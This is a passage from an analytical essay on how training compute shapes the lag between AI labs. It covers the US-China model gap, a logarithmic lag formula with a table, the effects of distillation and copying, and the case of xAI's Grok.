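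Copying saves a poorer lab some experiments, but it takes time. Even if the lab learned everything about a new model on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving its models. Richer labs copy too, especially from open-weight models. Ho also points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, as evidence that copying isn't enough. This evidence is weak, because without copying they might have needed to spend even more.

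Ho considers distillation the most promising approach but doubts that its savings reach tenfold. He concludes that all three approaches together probably leave the poorer lab behind, though he doesn't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this.

Chinese models have nonetheless stayed fairly close to the frontier, trailing US models by an average of seven months since 2023. Some measures show an even smaller gap. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026.

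That percentage is misleading, however. It seems to come from dividing the 39-point difference between two models' scores on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, by a total score of about 1,500. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage of the total score isn't meaningful. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the US model about 56% of the time, which is a small but real advantage. Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States.

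### Why a tenfold gap may mean only months

Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a large difference in compute can produce a fairly small lag. If two labs have equally good recipes and improve at the same rate, the lag is

lag in years = k × log(compute ratio) ÷ yearly gain at the frontier

With the frontier's gain of 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, their lowest, average and highest values of k give these lags in months:

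| Difference in compute | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 7 times | 5.1 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| 10 times | 6.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 35 times | 9.3 | 13.0 | 15.5 |

A lab with a tenth of the compute and an equally good recipe would be about eight months behind. The seven-month lag of Chinese models is therefore close to what you would expect from a seven- to tenfold compute disadvantage. It is also consistent with Ho's view that the poorer lab would remain behind, since a lab can stay less than a year behind indefinitely.

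The agreement could still be a coincidence. The equation describes the compute used to train a particular model, whereas the seven- to tenfold figures refer to countries or whole companies. If the final runs differ only threefold, compute explains about four months of the lag, and the other three must come from differences in the recipe, which may reflect the leader's larger research budget.

Distillation also makes the lag harder to interpret, because the same lag could reflect equally good methods and data or clearly worse ones, depending on how much Chinese labs gain by learning from US models. If training compute differs tenfold and distillation cuts the compute Chinese labs need by a factor of three, the lag should be only 4.4 months. A seven-month lag would then mean that the Chinese labs' own methods and data were about half as efficient as the Americans'.

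RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would still benefit from having more chips. A country with more compute can run many more copies of an equally good model. Parrack adds that running more copies will also increasingly speed up research, as AI systems do more of the work. Ho makes the same point about companies, so the lag between them could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same.

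### Grok and the limits of comparing a few companies

xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which rivals surpassed with about a tenth of the compute or less, show how badly training compute can predict a model's rank. xAI's total resources make this less puzzling. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, but at the end of 2025 xAI had the least compute of the five US developers. At 35% utilization, training Grok 4 would have occupied 300,000 H100s for about eight weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost around $800 million, well above the estimated cost of all OpenAI's final runs in 2024. xAI may have put an unusually large share of its compute into final runs and too little into experiments. The company hasn't published a breakdown, so poor data or weaker post-training could explain the result just as well.

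Among the five US developers, the relationship between compute and capability is too weak to support firm conclusions. In November 2026, the top two models on Epoch AI's index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were among the three developers with the most compute a year earlier. If compute and capability were unrelated, there would still be a 30% chance of this result. The developers' ranking by compute is also uncertain, because the estimated ranges for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic overlap.

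Adding the Chinese companies widens the range of compute but brings in other differences. They face export controls, may borrow more from rivals' models and earn much less. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

A better model can also lead to more compute, because it attracts customers and investors whose money the company can use to rent chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed large compute deals with Amazon and Google. Soon afterwards it agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Whether a comparison counts those chips as xAI's or Anthropic's depends on whether it was made before or after the deal, although Anthropic's models were already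 ahead by then.
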